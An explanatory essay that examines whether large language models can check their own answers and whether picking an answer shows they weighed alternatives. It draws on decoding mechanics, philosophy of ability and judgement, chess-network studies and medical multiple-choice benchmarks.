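# Whether AI systems can detect their own errors, and what choosing an answer shows about considering alternatives

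## How a language model gives an answer, and two arguments about whether it can check it

A large language model is a neural network that estimates what text is likely to follow a given passage. By repeating that step, it can write an essay or answer a question. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They make mistakes, often in fluent and confident prose, and researchers disagree about whether a model can find its own mistakes without help from a person or a tool such as a calculator.

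Two short arguments bear on that disagreement. One is for the view that a model cannot check its own answers, and the other is for the view that a model must have weighed the alternatives if it settles on an answer. Both depend on what happens inside a model when it answers.

### From a question to an answer

A language model splits a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The model's weights, the settings fixed during training, stay the same for every question. Its activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next, change with the input.

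After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A token with score $u_i$ gets the probability $e^{u_i} / \sum_j e^{u_j}$.

As an invented example, suppose there are only three possible tokens, and the model scores Sydney at 2.000, Canberra at 1.935 and Melbourne at 0.075. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities of 0.48 for Sydney, 0.45 for Canberra and 0.07 for Melbourne, and the model outputs Sydney. The answer is wrong because the capital is Canberra, whose probability was only 0.03 lower.

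Probabilities do not produce a word by themselves. A further rule, the decoding method, has to pick one token. Greedy decoding always outputs the token with the highest probability, which here means Sydney every time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, note that practitioners avoid greedy decoding with large models because the text comes out generic and repetitive. The usual method is sampling, a random draw in which a token's chance of coming out equals its probability. Plain sampling has the opposite fault: a vocabulary contains so many improbable tokens that one or another of them turns up often enough to make the text strange. So developers usually add a temperature setting, which divides every score by a fixed number before softmax. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the leading tokens, and close to 0 it approaches greedy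 decoding. For the Australian question, the chance of each answer would be:

| Decoding | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Most answers are longer than one token, so the model repeats the same process for each token. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model first generates "Charles" and adds it to the text. It then computes new probabilities for the next token, and "Darwin" is now the most likely.

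Training sets the weights that produce these probabilities. In the first stage, an algorithm runs the model over enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that comes next at each point. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer.

### How a finished answer becomes something to check

Each token a language model outputs is added to its input, so once it has answered "Sydney", that answer is part of the input just as the user's question is. The mechanism therefore allows the model to re-examine the answer in the tokens that follow.

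Many current models use this by writing a reasoning trace before they commit to an answer. The trace is text that works towards the final answer, and each line feeds into the lines after it. Phrases like "But wait" are common in such traces. A commenter on *Human like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests this is because a person can change course without putting the thought into words, but a model has to emit a token to record a decision that its later steps can use. On the Australian question, a model might start with Sydney as the largest city, write "wait", and then consider where the parliament sits.

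The second look can also be a separate step. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data into a model's behaviour, includes a self-verification test. The prompt contains a multiple-choice question, its options and a proposed answer, sometimes with the reasoning behind it, and the model has to judge the answer correct or incorrect. For the Australian question, the input would now be the question plus "Sydney", and the competing tokens would be verdicts instead of cities. The weights would be the same, but the activations would differ.

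Some researchers have a model check and revise its answer in a loop. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had a model draft a plan for a puzzle, such as restacking a set of blocks. They then prompted the same model to go through the plan action by action and judge whether the rules allowed each one. If the model rejected the plan, they added the plan and the critique to the prompt for the next attempt. The loop stopped when the model approved its plan or reached the maximum number of rounds.

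So a model can produce text that has the form of a check. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents this as a working method, in which a model that reasons well enough can both solve a problem and verify its solution. Argument A is a reason to doubt that one model can do both.

### Argument A: the check has to agree with the answer

1. The output is the answer that the model rates highest.
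2. A check of that answer consults the same ratings.
3. So the check must agree with the answer.
4. So the model cannot detect its own errors, as a person who re-does a sum can.

Detecting an error here means telling one's wrong answers from one's right ones, whether or not one can fix them. Tyen (2024), in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, splits self-correction into finding where the reasoning went wrong and backtracking to another solution. If Argument A works, the model reaches neither stage, because it never detects that it may have made a mistake.

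In the example, the model output Sydney because Sydney had the highest rating, 0.48. On this view, when the model is asked whether Sydney is right, it can use only the same ratings, which put Sydney first again. If Canberra had been ahead by the same small margin, the check would have approved Canberra. Because the check approves whichever answer is rated highest, it doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

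Premise 1 is strictly true only of greedy decoding. When the model samples at temperature 1, it outputs Canberra 45 times in 100, even though it rates Sydney higher. In those cases, a check based on those ratings would reject the right answer. A defender can restrict the argument to the model's top-rated answer without changing the remaining steps.

The closest published statement of this argument, including the comparison with people, is *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), an essay that began as a column in Communications of the ACM. Kambhampati is a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a former head of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The essay describes models as doing approximate retrieval, meaning that they rebuild a likely continuation word by word from patterns in their training text rather than solving the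 problem. Kambhampati grants that people sometimes correct their own wrong guesses by criticising them, but writes that for language models "there seems to be no basis for that assumption".

Kambhampati questions a common reason for optimism, which is that many problems are easier to check than to solve. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, use the example of colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Finding such a colouring can take a long search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection in turn. This difference applies to procedures that search and check. They argue that if a model retrieves instead, the difficulty of the underlying task should make little difference to how well it performs, and there is no reason to expect it to verify better than it answers.

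This is a weaker claim than Argument A. Kambhampati holds that models verifying solutions both pass bad ones and fail good ones, whereas Step 3 implies that a model's check would never reject its answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) come closer to the argument's reasoning in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They ask why a model able to correct itself would not answer correctly at the first attempt, and suggest that a well-prompted first response "should already be optimal".

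The LessWrong essay draws a weaker contrast between people and models, one of degree. A person asked for three plus negative five may answer "negative two" from memory, or may first think that the logic needs a second look. The essay treats that thought as a skill that people have practised until it became automatic. Its author believes that models have fewer and worse skills of this kind, but expects training to narrow the gap.

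*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) uses information theory to make premise 2 more exact. It starts from the observation that a model evaluating its own output has the same training data and blind spots that produced that output. Suppose the model's check accepts at least 99 of every 100 wrong answers. Even if it also accepts every right answer, an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Someone who gave the answer a 50% chance of being right before the check should give it no more than about 50.3% after the check accepts it.

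Brilliant's more general result uses a hidden variable $Z$, which stands for the kinds of input on which a family of models tends to fail. Let $G$ be the answer, $T$ whether it is right, and $S$ the score that the check gives it. Assume that, given $G$ and $Z$, the score carries no further information about correctness. Then

$$I(T;S \mid G) \le I(T;Z \mid G),$$

which means that the check can tell us no more about correctness, beyond what the answer itself reveals, than the blind-spot variable could. The same ceiling applies to any number of repeated critiques, so ten approvals may be worth no more than one. Most of the force of this comes from the assumption. Brilliant is explicit that the bounds are conditional and that the paper does not claim all self-evaluation fails. A fresh copy of the same model, without the reasoning that led to the answer, might make errors that overlap less with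 the original ones.

According to a related theorem in *Odds Law* (2026), if every verifier in a chain is a function of the same evidence, the chain cannot beat the best decision that the evidence allows. But the first answer may not have made the best use of that evidence, in which case a check could improve on it without any new information. Argument A therefore works only if the first answer is already the model's best judgement. Premise 1 establishes this only if "rates highest" means something like "judges most likely to be correct".

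The sceptical texts by Kambhampati and by Huang and colleagues date from 2023 and early 2024, and later work has produced contrary results. Bohnet and colleagues used the loop of drafting and critique to raise the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, from 49.8% to 89.3% on a set of block-stacking problems, with no outside verifier. Their critique prompt spelled out the conditions each action had to meet, and not every question has such explicit rules.

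### Argument B: picking an answer means having considered the others

1. The model picked X as right.
2. To pick X as right is to judge X correct over its rivals.
3. So the model considered the rivals.
4. So the model can consider alternatives.

In the Australian example, Canberra's 0.45 makes it look as if the model hesitated between two cities, as a person might, and narrowly chose the wrong one. Melbourne's 0.07 makes it look as if the model also considered Melbourne and rejected it.

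Argument B seems to exist only in informal discussion, with no paper by a named author defending it in this form. The literature does contain wording that could suggest it. In their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin write that a model "chooses" a word, and that sampling favours tokens "that the model thinks have a high probability". In context this is shorthand for softmax followed by a decoding rule, and they draw no conclusion about deliberation from it. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses similar language. Its experiments present a model with a social situation, such as one involving a poem worth four stars, and a set of possible remarks. The paper defines the model's "choice" as the probabilities the model gives to the remarks, rescaled to add up to 1. This definition makes choice measurable, but it does not include premise 2.

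### The premise that both arguments need

To select an answer is to produce it instead of others, and any process that does this counts, even the roll of a die. To judge an answer correct is to assess it against a standard it could have failed to meet. To consider alternatives is to represent other possible answers and let reasons for or against them affect the result. Both arguments start from a selection and work only if that selection was also a judgement.

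This idea is the second premise of Argument B. Without it, Sydney's higher rating means only that one number was larger than another, and step 3 does not follow. In Argument A, the same idea connects the first two premises. The ratings in premise 1 are the ones that selected Sydney, while a check is meant to determine whether Sydney is correct. The check is limited to those ratings only if they are already the model's judgment of correctness and the model has no other.

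Both arguments depend on the premise that a model makes a judgement when it selects an answer. According to Argument A, a later check can only repeat that judgement, so the model is less capable than a person who can redo a sum. According to Argument B, the judgement shows that the model can compare one answer with another. Both conclusions could be true, since the model might have compared Canberra with Sydney, chosen wrongly, and had no independent way to check its choice. If selection is not judgement, neither argument works as stated. Either conclusion could still be true, but it would need support beyond the fact that the model gave an answer.

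## Why selecting an answer is not the same as judging it correct

Argument B goes from the premise that a model "picked X as right" to the conclusion that it can consider alternatives. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital. "Picked as right" could mean that the model selected Sydney, in the sense that it gave that answer. It could also mean that the model judged Sydney correct, for example by checking whether the national parliament sits there, or that it considered alternatives, so that reasons for or against Canberra and Melbourne affected its answer.

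The phrase "picked X as right" has a different meaning in each premise. Premise 1, that the model picked X as right, is true of every answer if the phrase means only that the model selected X. Premise 2 equates picking X as right with judging X correct over its rivals, which is true only if the phrase also means that the model considered those rivals. But if the phrase has that meaning in premise 1, the premise assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

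A program can select an answer without making any judgement. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal probability. It could produce any text, so it will occasionally answer "Canberra" when someone asks for the capital of Australia.

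Judging an answer correct and considering alternatives can also occur separately. Someone can check a coloured network, the example that Stechly and colleagues used, without comparing it with another colouring. A quiz contestant may weigh Sydney against Canberra, find slightly stronger reasons for Sydney, and answer "Sydney" without judging it correct. *A Limitation on the Agency Involved in Judgment* credits the philosopher Ernest Sosa with the general point that when the evidence only weakly favours a claim, people are prepared to guess that it is true but not to judge that it is.

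Philosophers use "picking" in a narrower sense, which comes from "Picking and Choosing" (1977) by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that, in their terms, people choose when they decide for reasons and pick when they are indifferent between the options. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a bowl of apparently identical candies. A guest who may take only one, and would rather have one than none, has no reason to take one candy instead of another. "Picked" can't have this sense in Argument B, since the model's scores for Sydney and Canberra differ. But the candy bowl is an everyday case of a person selecting one thing over others without a reason that favours it.

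### The same output from different processes

Suppose a student has memorised a leaked answer key. Question 3 asks for the capital of Australia, and the key gives C, which is Canberra. The student writes C, perhaps without reading the question. Another student gives the same answer after recalling where the parliament sits and ruling out the other cities. The first student may well believe that C is correct, because the key came from a good source, but has not compared Canberra with anything. If the examiner reorders the options so that C is Sydney, the first student will still write C.

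Harding and Sharadin describe a similar case, in which Kevin reliably separates Ming dynasty vases from forgeries because he has seen these vases before and memorised their labels. His results are evidence that he can recognise the vases, not that he can detect forgeries. But if he had memorised every Ming vase there is, they think it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. Their objection applies when remembering and detecting could give different answers.

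In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines an extreme case of memorisation, a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour of typing. Whatever a person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in its replies. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even the behaviourist view that Block attacks requires sensible replies to anything a questioner might type, so it does not support Argument B's inference from a single answer.

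In the opening, a chess program may find the position in a stored book and play the move listed there. Without the book, it may search by trying out possible moves, following the replies, and comparing the resulting positions. Both methods can produce the same move, but only the search involves comparing alternatives during the game.

Neural networks complicate this contrast. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a network with a search, but the network can also play alone by making one pass over the position and taking the move it rates highest. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that the network represents future moves in its activations, and that these representations are crucial to its output in some positions. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple classifier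 could use the activations to predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. A single pass can therefore include some look-ahead without a separate search, which makes it different from consulting a very large opening book.

A chess network can select one move even when it estimates a better chance of winning after another. Leela has one output that rates the legal moves and another that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer rated the winning move highest, but the final output was a different move. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it selected. When the researchers ran the search that Leela's developers use to generate training data, it favoured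 the correct move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

So the move a network selects need not be the one it rates highest. But Leela is not a language model, and its developers trained the winning-chance output specifically to assess positions. A language model may or may not have anything comparable.

A person who immediately gives the right answer may or may not have judged it correct. Most adults asked for seven times eight say 56 without considering 54, but they would stand by their answer and could show that 54 is wrong. *Knowing That P Without Believing that P* recounts the case of Jean, a student whom the philosopher Colin Radford invented in 1966. Jean is sure that he knows no English history, but when asked when Queen Elizabeth died, he gives the right year, 1603, while feeling that he is guessing. Radford thought that Jean knew the date without believing it, and the standard reply is that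 this is not a clear case of knowledge. On either view, Jean selected the right answer without judging it correct.

Some fast selections may involve no comparison even when two options are visible. Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2020), in *Choosing fast and simply*, trained starlings to peck at six symbols, each of which led to a certain amount of food after a certain delay. Sometimes one symbol lit up and sometimes two. If the birds compared the symbols before choosing, they should have taken longer when there were two, but on average they responded as fast or faster. The researchers propose that each symbol sets off its own build-up towards a peck, that the build-up is faster for more profitable symbols, and that the bird pecks the symbol whose build-up finishes first. The birds had already learned the value of each symbol, so they could favour the better one without comparing the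 two when they chose.

### Whether scoring every token counts as weighing the answers

The best defence of Argument B is that a model scores every possible token before it outputs one. It also scored "Canberra" and "Melbourne", and "Sydney" scored higher. The scores depend on the question and were shaped by training on enormous amounts of text, much of it true. On this view, the model weighs every possible answer whenever it produces a token, more thoroughly than any person could.

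A standard model compares possible answers only late and in a very limited way. Each token's score comes from multiplying the final activations by that token's own weights, so Canberra's weights play no part in Sydney's score. The two scores first affect each other in softmax, which divides by a total to produce probabilities. In the invented example, deleting Canberra from the vocabulary would leave Sydney's score at 2.000 but raise its probability from 0.48 to 0.87. Deleting Sydney instead would raise Canberra's probability from 0.45 to 0.87. Either deletion makes the remaining city more probable, whether it is the right answer or the wrong one, without adding any evidence that it is the capital.

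The defence also covers too much, because it would apply to a table of how often each word follows "is" in a set of newspapers. The table gives every word a score, and a program could output the word with the highest. If scoring alternatives were enough for considering them, that program would have considered whether Melbourne is the capital of Australia, and would have done the same for every other word in the table, including words that don't name cities.

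One answer can begin with several different tokens, so competing tokens are not the same as competing answers. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), which studies whether models assign sensible probabilities to words such as "red" and "blue", therefore adds together the probabilities of "red", "Red" and the versions with a space in front. Splitting an answer's probability between spellings can change which answer the model outputs. Suppose that Sydney's 0.48 is split between "Sydney" at 0.28 and "sydney" at 0.20, while all of Canberra's 0.45 belongs to one spelling. Greedy decoding now outputs Canberra, although Sydney has the higher total.

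When a model faces a multiple-choice question, its response may begin with an answer letter, a space or the first word of some reasoning, so some tokens that compete with an answer are not answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliably models perform when the prompt varies, therefore also measures confidence among the answer letters alone. This adjusted figure still covers only the first token, so if the model reasons before answering, the figure does not measure the probability of the answer the model eventually gives.

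An answer can also have a high score without being likely to be correct. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, points out that an answer's tokens can be very probable because they follow from faulty reasoning. If a model has written that 17 + 26 = 33, then "33" is a likely continuation of "so the total is". Harding and Sharadin give an example in which the answer happens to be right. A user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct sum, but by following the instruction rather than by adding.

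Token probabilities are often informative about correctness, and *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports such a link in reasoning traces. But this link doesn't show that a model considered alternatives, just as a thermometer reading can be informative about illness without the thermometer considering any diagnoses. Sydney's high score could come from weighing reasons for and against each city, or from little more than how often "Australia" and "Sydney" appear together.

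The defender can still reasonably argue that the scores may summarise work done in earlier layers, where the model represented both cities along with facts about them. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that the network in the chess engine Leela considers several possible sequences of moves within a single pass. If a language model did the equivalent with answers, it would be considering alternatives even if it wrote only one word. But the model could have written "Sydney" whether or not it had considered alternatives, so showing that it did takes experiments on its activations or on how its answers change across many cases. Researchers have begun to run these experiments.

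### From one answer to a general ability

The last step of Argument B goes from "the model considered the rivals" to "the model can consider alternatives". This step is safe in one simple sense of "can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a view on which people are able, in this sense, to do whatever they do, so someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. But "can consider alternatives" normally means an ability that a person could rely on next time. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with the philosopher Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player, who may hit the bull once in a lifetime and still lack the ability to hit it.

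Failures are just as hard to interpret on their own. A good golfer who misses an easy putt can still make such putts, and a language model that gives one wrong answer may still have the capability being tested. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists some ordinary reasons for such errors: the model's output may vary from run to run, the question may be ambiguous, or the software may misread the answer.

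In a set of chess puzzles, the Leela network favoured the right move at an intermediate layer but then played a different one. Sandmann and colleagues found that the later layers increasingly favoured safe play, while most of the winning moves began a line that sacrificed material. When they altered the activations to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network played the correct moves in 71.7% of the puzzles. Someone who saw only the original moves might have concluded that it could not solve them.

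A model may also lack the opportunity to use an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts a trained tennis player on court with the same player miles from any court and without a racquet. Away from the court, the player still has the general ability to serve but no opportunity to use it. Similarly, a model limited to a single-letter answer has no room to write out the rival answers and discuss them. A poor result under that limit is weak evidence about what the model would do if it could write a longer answer.

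Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They use quotation marks because they do not assume that models are agents. Testing whether a model can consider alternatives therefore means using many questions and several ways of asking them, and ruling out success by coincidence, as with Kevin's memorised vases.

### What would be evidence of considering alternatives

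Three kinds of behaviour would support the claim that a model considers alternatives:

1. It names rival answers that the question did not supply. Asked for Australia's capital, it brings up Sydney and Melbourne as well as Canberra.
2. It says why each rival fails, with a reason specific to that rival. Sydney is the largest city, but the parliament does not sit there. Melbourne housed the parliament only until 1927.
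3. It changes its answer properly when someone removes the option it favoured.

None of these is conclusive in a single case. A model could reproduce the remarks about Sydney and Melbourne from its training text, just as the person in Block's example, who memorises replies in Chinese, can answer sensibly without understanding a word. Using an invented country avoids this problem. Suppose a story describes an inland town where the parliament meets, a larger port and an old royal city. If the model says the port is not the capital because the parliament meets elsewhere, a researcher can move the parliament to the port and ask again. The answer should change to the port. If it stays the same, the stated reason probably did not affect it.

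Researchers also need to be careful when they remove the favoured option, because a model that only ranks tokens can pass an easy version of the test. In the Australian example, if a researcher removes Sydney, the next-ranked token is Canberra, which is correct. A harder version removes the correct answer and adds "none of these". A model that first answered "Canberra" would then choose between Sydney, Melbourne and "none of these". If it only ranked the cities by how strongly they are associated with Australia, it will probably choose Sydney, whereas if it checked each city against what makes a city the capital, it should reject both and answer "none of these".

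## What tests show about whether models weigh the other answers

Researchers have tested many models this way, mostly with medical exam questions. A low score could mean that a model cannot weigh the other answers, that it does so only when something in the prompt leads it to, or that the question format is unfamiliar. Which explanation is right matters for Argument B, which concludes only that a model *can* consider alternatives.

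### Taking away the right option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the harder version of the removal test. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and replaced the right option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this was now the correct choice, and 68 questions remained after the check. Six models answered both versions of each question and wrote out their reasoning each time.

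DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 63 right answers to 57 (92.65% to 83.82%). OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, fell from 65 to 54 (95.59% to 79.41%). Among the four standard models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 to 29 (80.88% to 42.65%), and the other three lost between 18 and 25 right answers each.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a question should do equally well on both versions, so they interpret the drops in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching. But a model that only ranked the options by association would score close to zero on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 answered 57 of the 68 correctly, and even Llama answered 29 correctly. So the models could reject every listed answer, but the standard models did so unreliably.

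The clinician's check removed nearly a third of the altered questions, which points to a weakness in the method. Many medical questions ask for the most appropriate treatment or the most likely cause. If someone deletes the best option, the second best may still be defensible, so a model that chooses it has not clearly made a mistake.

In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models, using more than 3,000 questions from three medical collections. They also asked the models to pick out the three wrong options, and to answer without any options. The table gives some of the average scores, in per cent.

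| Model | Pick the right option | Pick the three wrong options | Right option replaced by "none" | No options given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6 | 90.1 | 64.1 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9 | 82.2 | 55.2 | 84.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.1 | 86.0 | 63.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.4 | 73.8 | 42.0 | 79.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.6 | 31.2 | 30.1 | 70.6 |
| MedGemma-4B | 64.6 | 40.7 | 5.9 | 69.9 |
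| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6 | 39.6 | 15.0 | 67.5 |

Every model did worst when the right option was missing. Faulty questions could explain some of this. GPT-5-mini's score on the 1,259 MedQA questions fell from 94.4% to 72.4%, and faulty questions could account for the whole fall if nearly a third of the 1,259 still had a defensible option after the change. They are a less likely explanation for Llama-3.3-70B, which scored about the same on the full set (41.7%) as on the 68 questions the clinician had approved (42.65%), although 68 questions leave a wide margin of error.

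Models also seem to start with a bias against "none". When Cocchieri and colleagues hid the question and showed only the options, GPT-5-mini chose "none" 5.4% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random picks among four options. With the question visible, it chose "none" 64.1% of the time, so the question's content had a large effect on its choice despite this bias.

Extra medical training may strengthen this habit. MedGemma-4B, a medical version of Google's Gemma-3-4B, beats the general model by nine points on ordinary questions but scores 5.9% when the right option is missing, against 15.0% for the general model. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training may lead models to assume that one of the listed options must be correct. Some of the low scores in this test therefore come from an unfamiliar kind of question and do not show that the models cannot reject a wrong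 answer.

### Picking out the wrong option

In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (2023), Balepur, Palta and Rudinger tested how well an earlier generation of models could eliminate wrong answers. They cut science and common-sense questions down to two options, one right and one wrong, and asked the models to name the right option in some trials and the wrong one in others. On all four sets of questions, every model was better at identifying the right option than at identifying the wrong one.

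When a question has only two options, identifying the right one also identifies the wrong one. But GPT-3.5's choice of the right option often conflicted with its choice of the wrong one. On one set of science questions, when it answered without writing out any reasoning, choosing and eliminating led to the same answer 72.3% of the time. When the researchers asked it twice for the right option, the two answers agreed 98.2% of the time, so random variation explains very little of the mismatch. Written reasoning raised the agreement between choosing and eliminating to 81.4% for GPT-3.5, but lowered it from 89.7% to 77.2% on the same questions for Falcon-180B, an openly available model.

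The smallest models often scored below 50% at elimination, which is worse than guessing and means they named the right option more often than the wrong one when asked for the wrong one. This suggests they had some idea of the answer but did not follow the instruction. Balepur and colleagues suspect the training text contains many explanations of why right answers are right and far fewer of why wrong answers are wrong. They also found that many of the models' explanations went wrong on questions that already contained a "not", such as one about what a person called Grace would not do. Asking for the wrong answer to such a question adds a second negative.

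These results look more like trouble with an unfamiliar task than an inability to reject answers. The gap was smaller in larger models, and it has nearly closed in some newer ones. When Cocchieri and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-5-mini picked the right option 90.6% of the time and the three wrong ones 90.1% of the time. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, dropped from 65.6% on the first task to 31.2% on the second, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

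However, a high score at elimination doesn't show that a model considered the wrong options, because the model can find the right answer and then list whatever is left. GPT-5-mini did something like this in one of the tests with a hidden question. It matched option D to a nerve disorder called Guillain-Barré syndrome and concluded that if D was correct, the wrong options must be A, B and C.

Balepur and colleagues tried to prevent this shortcut. When they asked for written reasoning, their prompt included worked examples of how to argue against the wrong option without mentioning the right one. They also avoided arithmetic questions, because even a person would find it very hard to explain why 2 + 2 × 2 is not 4 without first working out that it is 6.

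### Answering with and without a list

A multiple-choice question supplies the alternative answers, so a model that chooses mainly by comparing them should do much worse when the options are removed.

In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 medical cases. In one, a man has sudden chest pain and shortness of breath, and the ten options include a heart attack, a torn aorta and a blood clot in the lung. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 147 cases (90.7%) correctly when shown the options and 144 (88.9%) without them. DeepSeek R1 answered 140 (86.4%) correctly with the options and 131 (80.9%) without them.

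So these models don't depend much on having the other diagnoses listed for them. The scores don't show whether the models come up with alternatives of their own and weigh those, or go straight from the symptoms to a diagnosis in both formats. The open prompt did ask for other possible diagnoses, but Bajwa and colleagues scored accuracy only on the main one.

Smaller models can do better without a list of options. Gemma-3-4B scored 67.5% when it had to write its own answer and 55.6% when it had four options to choose from. Written answers were marked more leniently, since an AI judge could accept one that matched none of the original options. But Cocchieri and colleagues found that at most a tenth of the answers in each collection fell outside the options, so leniency probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Plausible wrong options seem to have led the small models away from answers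 they would otherwise have given. A model that is simply distracted by another option isn't considering alternatives in the sense used here, which means responding to reasons.

Larger models can also use the options as clues to what the question was. With the question hidden, GPT-5-mini picked the right option 45.8% of the time. In one case the options were a foot brace, two operations and "reassurance". The model inferred that the question was probably about a baby whose foot turned inwards, reasoned that this usually gets better without treatment, and correctly chose reassurance. It used the other options to reach the answer, but it could not have weighed them against the facts of the case, which were hidden.

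The most recent comparison of the two formats shows a much larger gap. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) used three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and cautious. Six models had to match each text to a writer and, in a separate condition, estimate the writers' ages without being given the three possible ages. The table shows how often each model was right about the 17-year-old's text.

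| Model | Matching to one of three writers | Estimating the age freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 33 of 36 (92%) | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 of 17 (71%) | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 of 40 (50%) | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 of 42 (19%) | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 42 (19%) | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 4 of 42 (10%) | 0% |

Lee concludes that success at matching partly reflects an ability to rule out the two other writers, which is much easier than estimating an age without any options. If so, the models are using the alternatives they are given. But the two columns are scored differently, so the same judgement can be wrong as a free estimate and still lead to the right match. A free estimate counted as correct if it was within three years of 17, or if it was a range that included 17. A model that thought the writer was about 22 would be wrong, yet in the matching task it could reasonably choose the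 17-year-old, who is closer to 22 than the 28-year-old is. The study also used only three texts, all on one topic, so it can't show how common such gaps between the two tasks are.

### Drawing up a list of candidates

None of these formats requires a differential diagnosis, the list of possible diagnoses that doctors often have to draw up before they have enough information to settle on one.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 published cases. Each case unfolded in stages, from the first symptoms to test results and treatment, with questions at each stage. According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, all 21 models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to give an adequate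 differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The paper says, slightly more cautiously, that failure rates for differentials "often" exceeded 80%.

This suggests that models can select an answer without being able to set out the alternatives, but the strict scoring makes the evidence weaker than it looks. A model passed a question only if it listed every correct entry in the answer key and no incorrect ones. If the key had four diagnoses, a model that named only three of them failed, as did one that named all four and added a fifth.

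A model could fail much more often at giving a differential than at giving a final diagnosis, even if it is equally good at every decision involved. Suppose it is 90% accurate each time it decides whether a diagnosis belongs on a list, and its errors are independent. If a final diagnosis takes one such decision, the model fails 10% of the time. If a differential takes eight, the model gets them all right with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, so it fails 57% of the time.

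The study's own statistics suggest that something like this happened. Rao and colleagues also used a measure of accuracy that evidently gives credit for partly correct answers. On that measure, accuracy was 0.13 above the baseline for final diagnoses and 0.08 below the same baseline for differentials, a gap of 21 percentage points. The headline failure rates imply a gap of at least 70 points. Models were still worse at listing possible diagnoses than at naming the final one, but strict scoring made the difference look more than three times as large.

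Part of the remaining gap may also have little to do with considering alternatives. The differential came early, when the model had less information about the patient. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, so the results show little about how the models would do with more reasoning. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, Susana Manso García, a general practitioner, added that the cases were publicly available and may have been in the models' training data. If so, a model could have memorized some of the final diagnoses. She also noted that medical students did the scoring, which adds some subjectivity.

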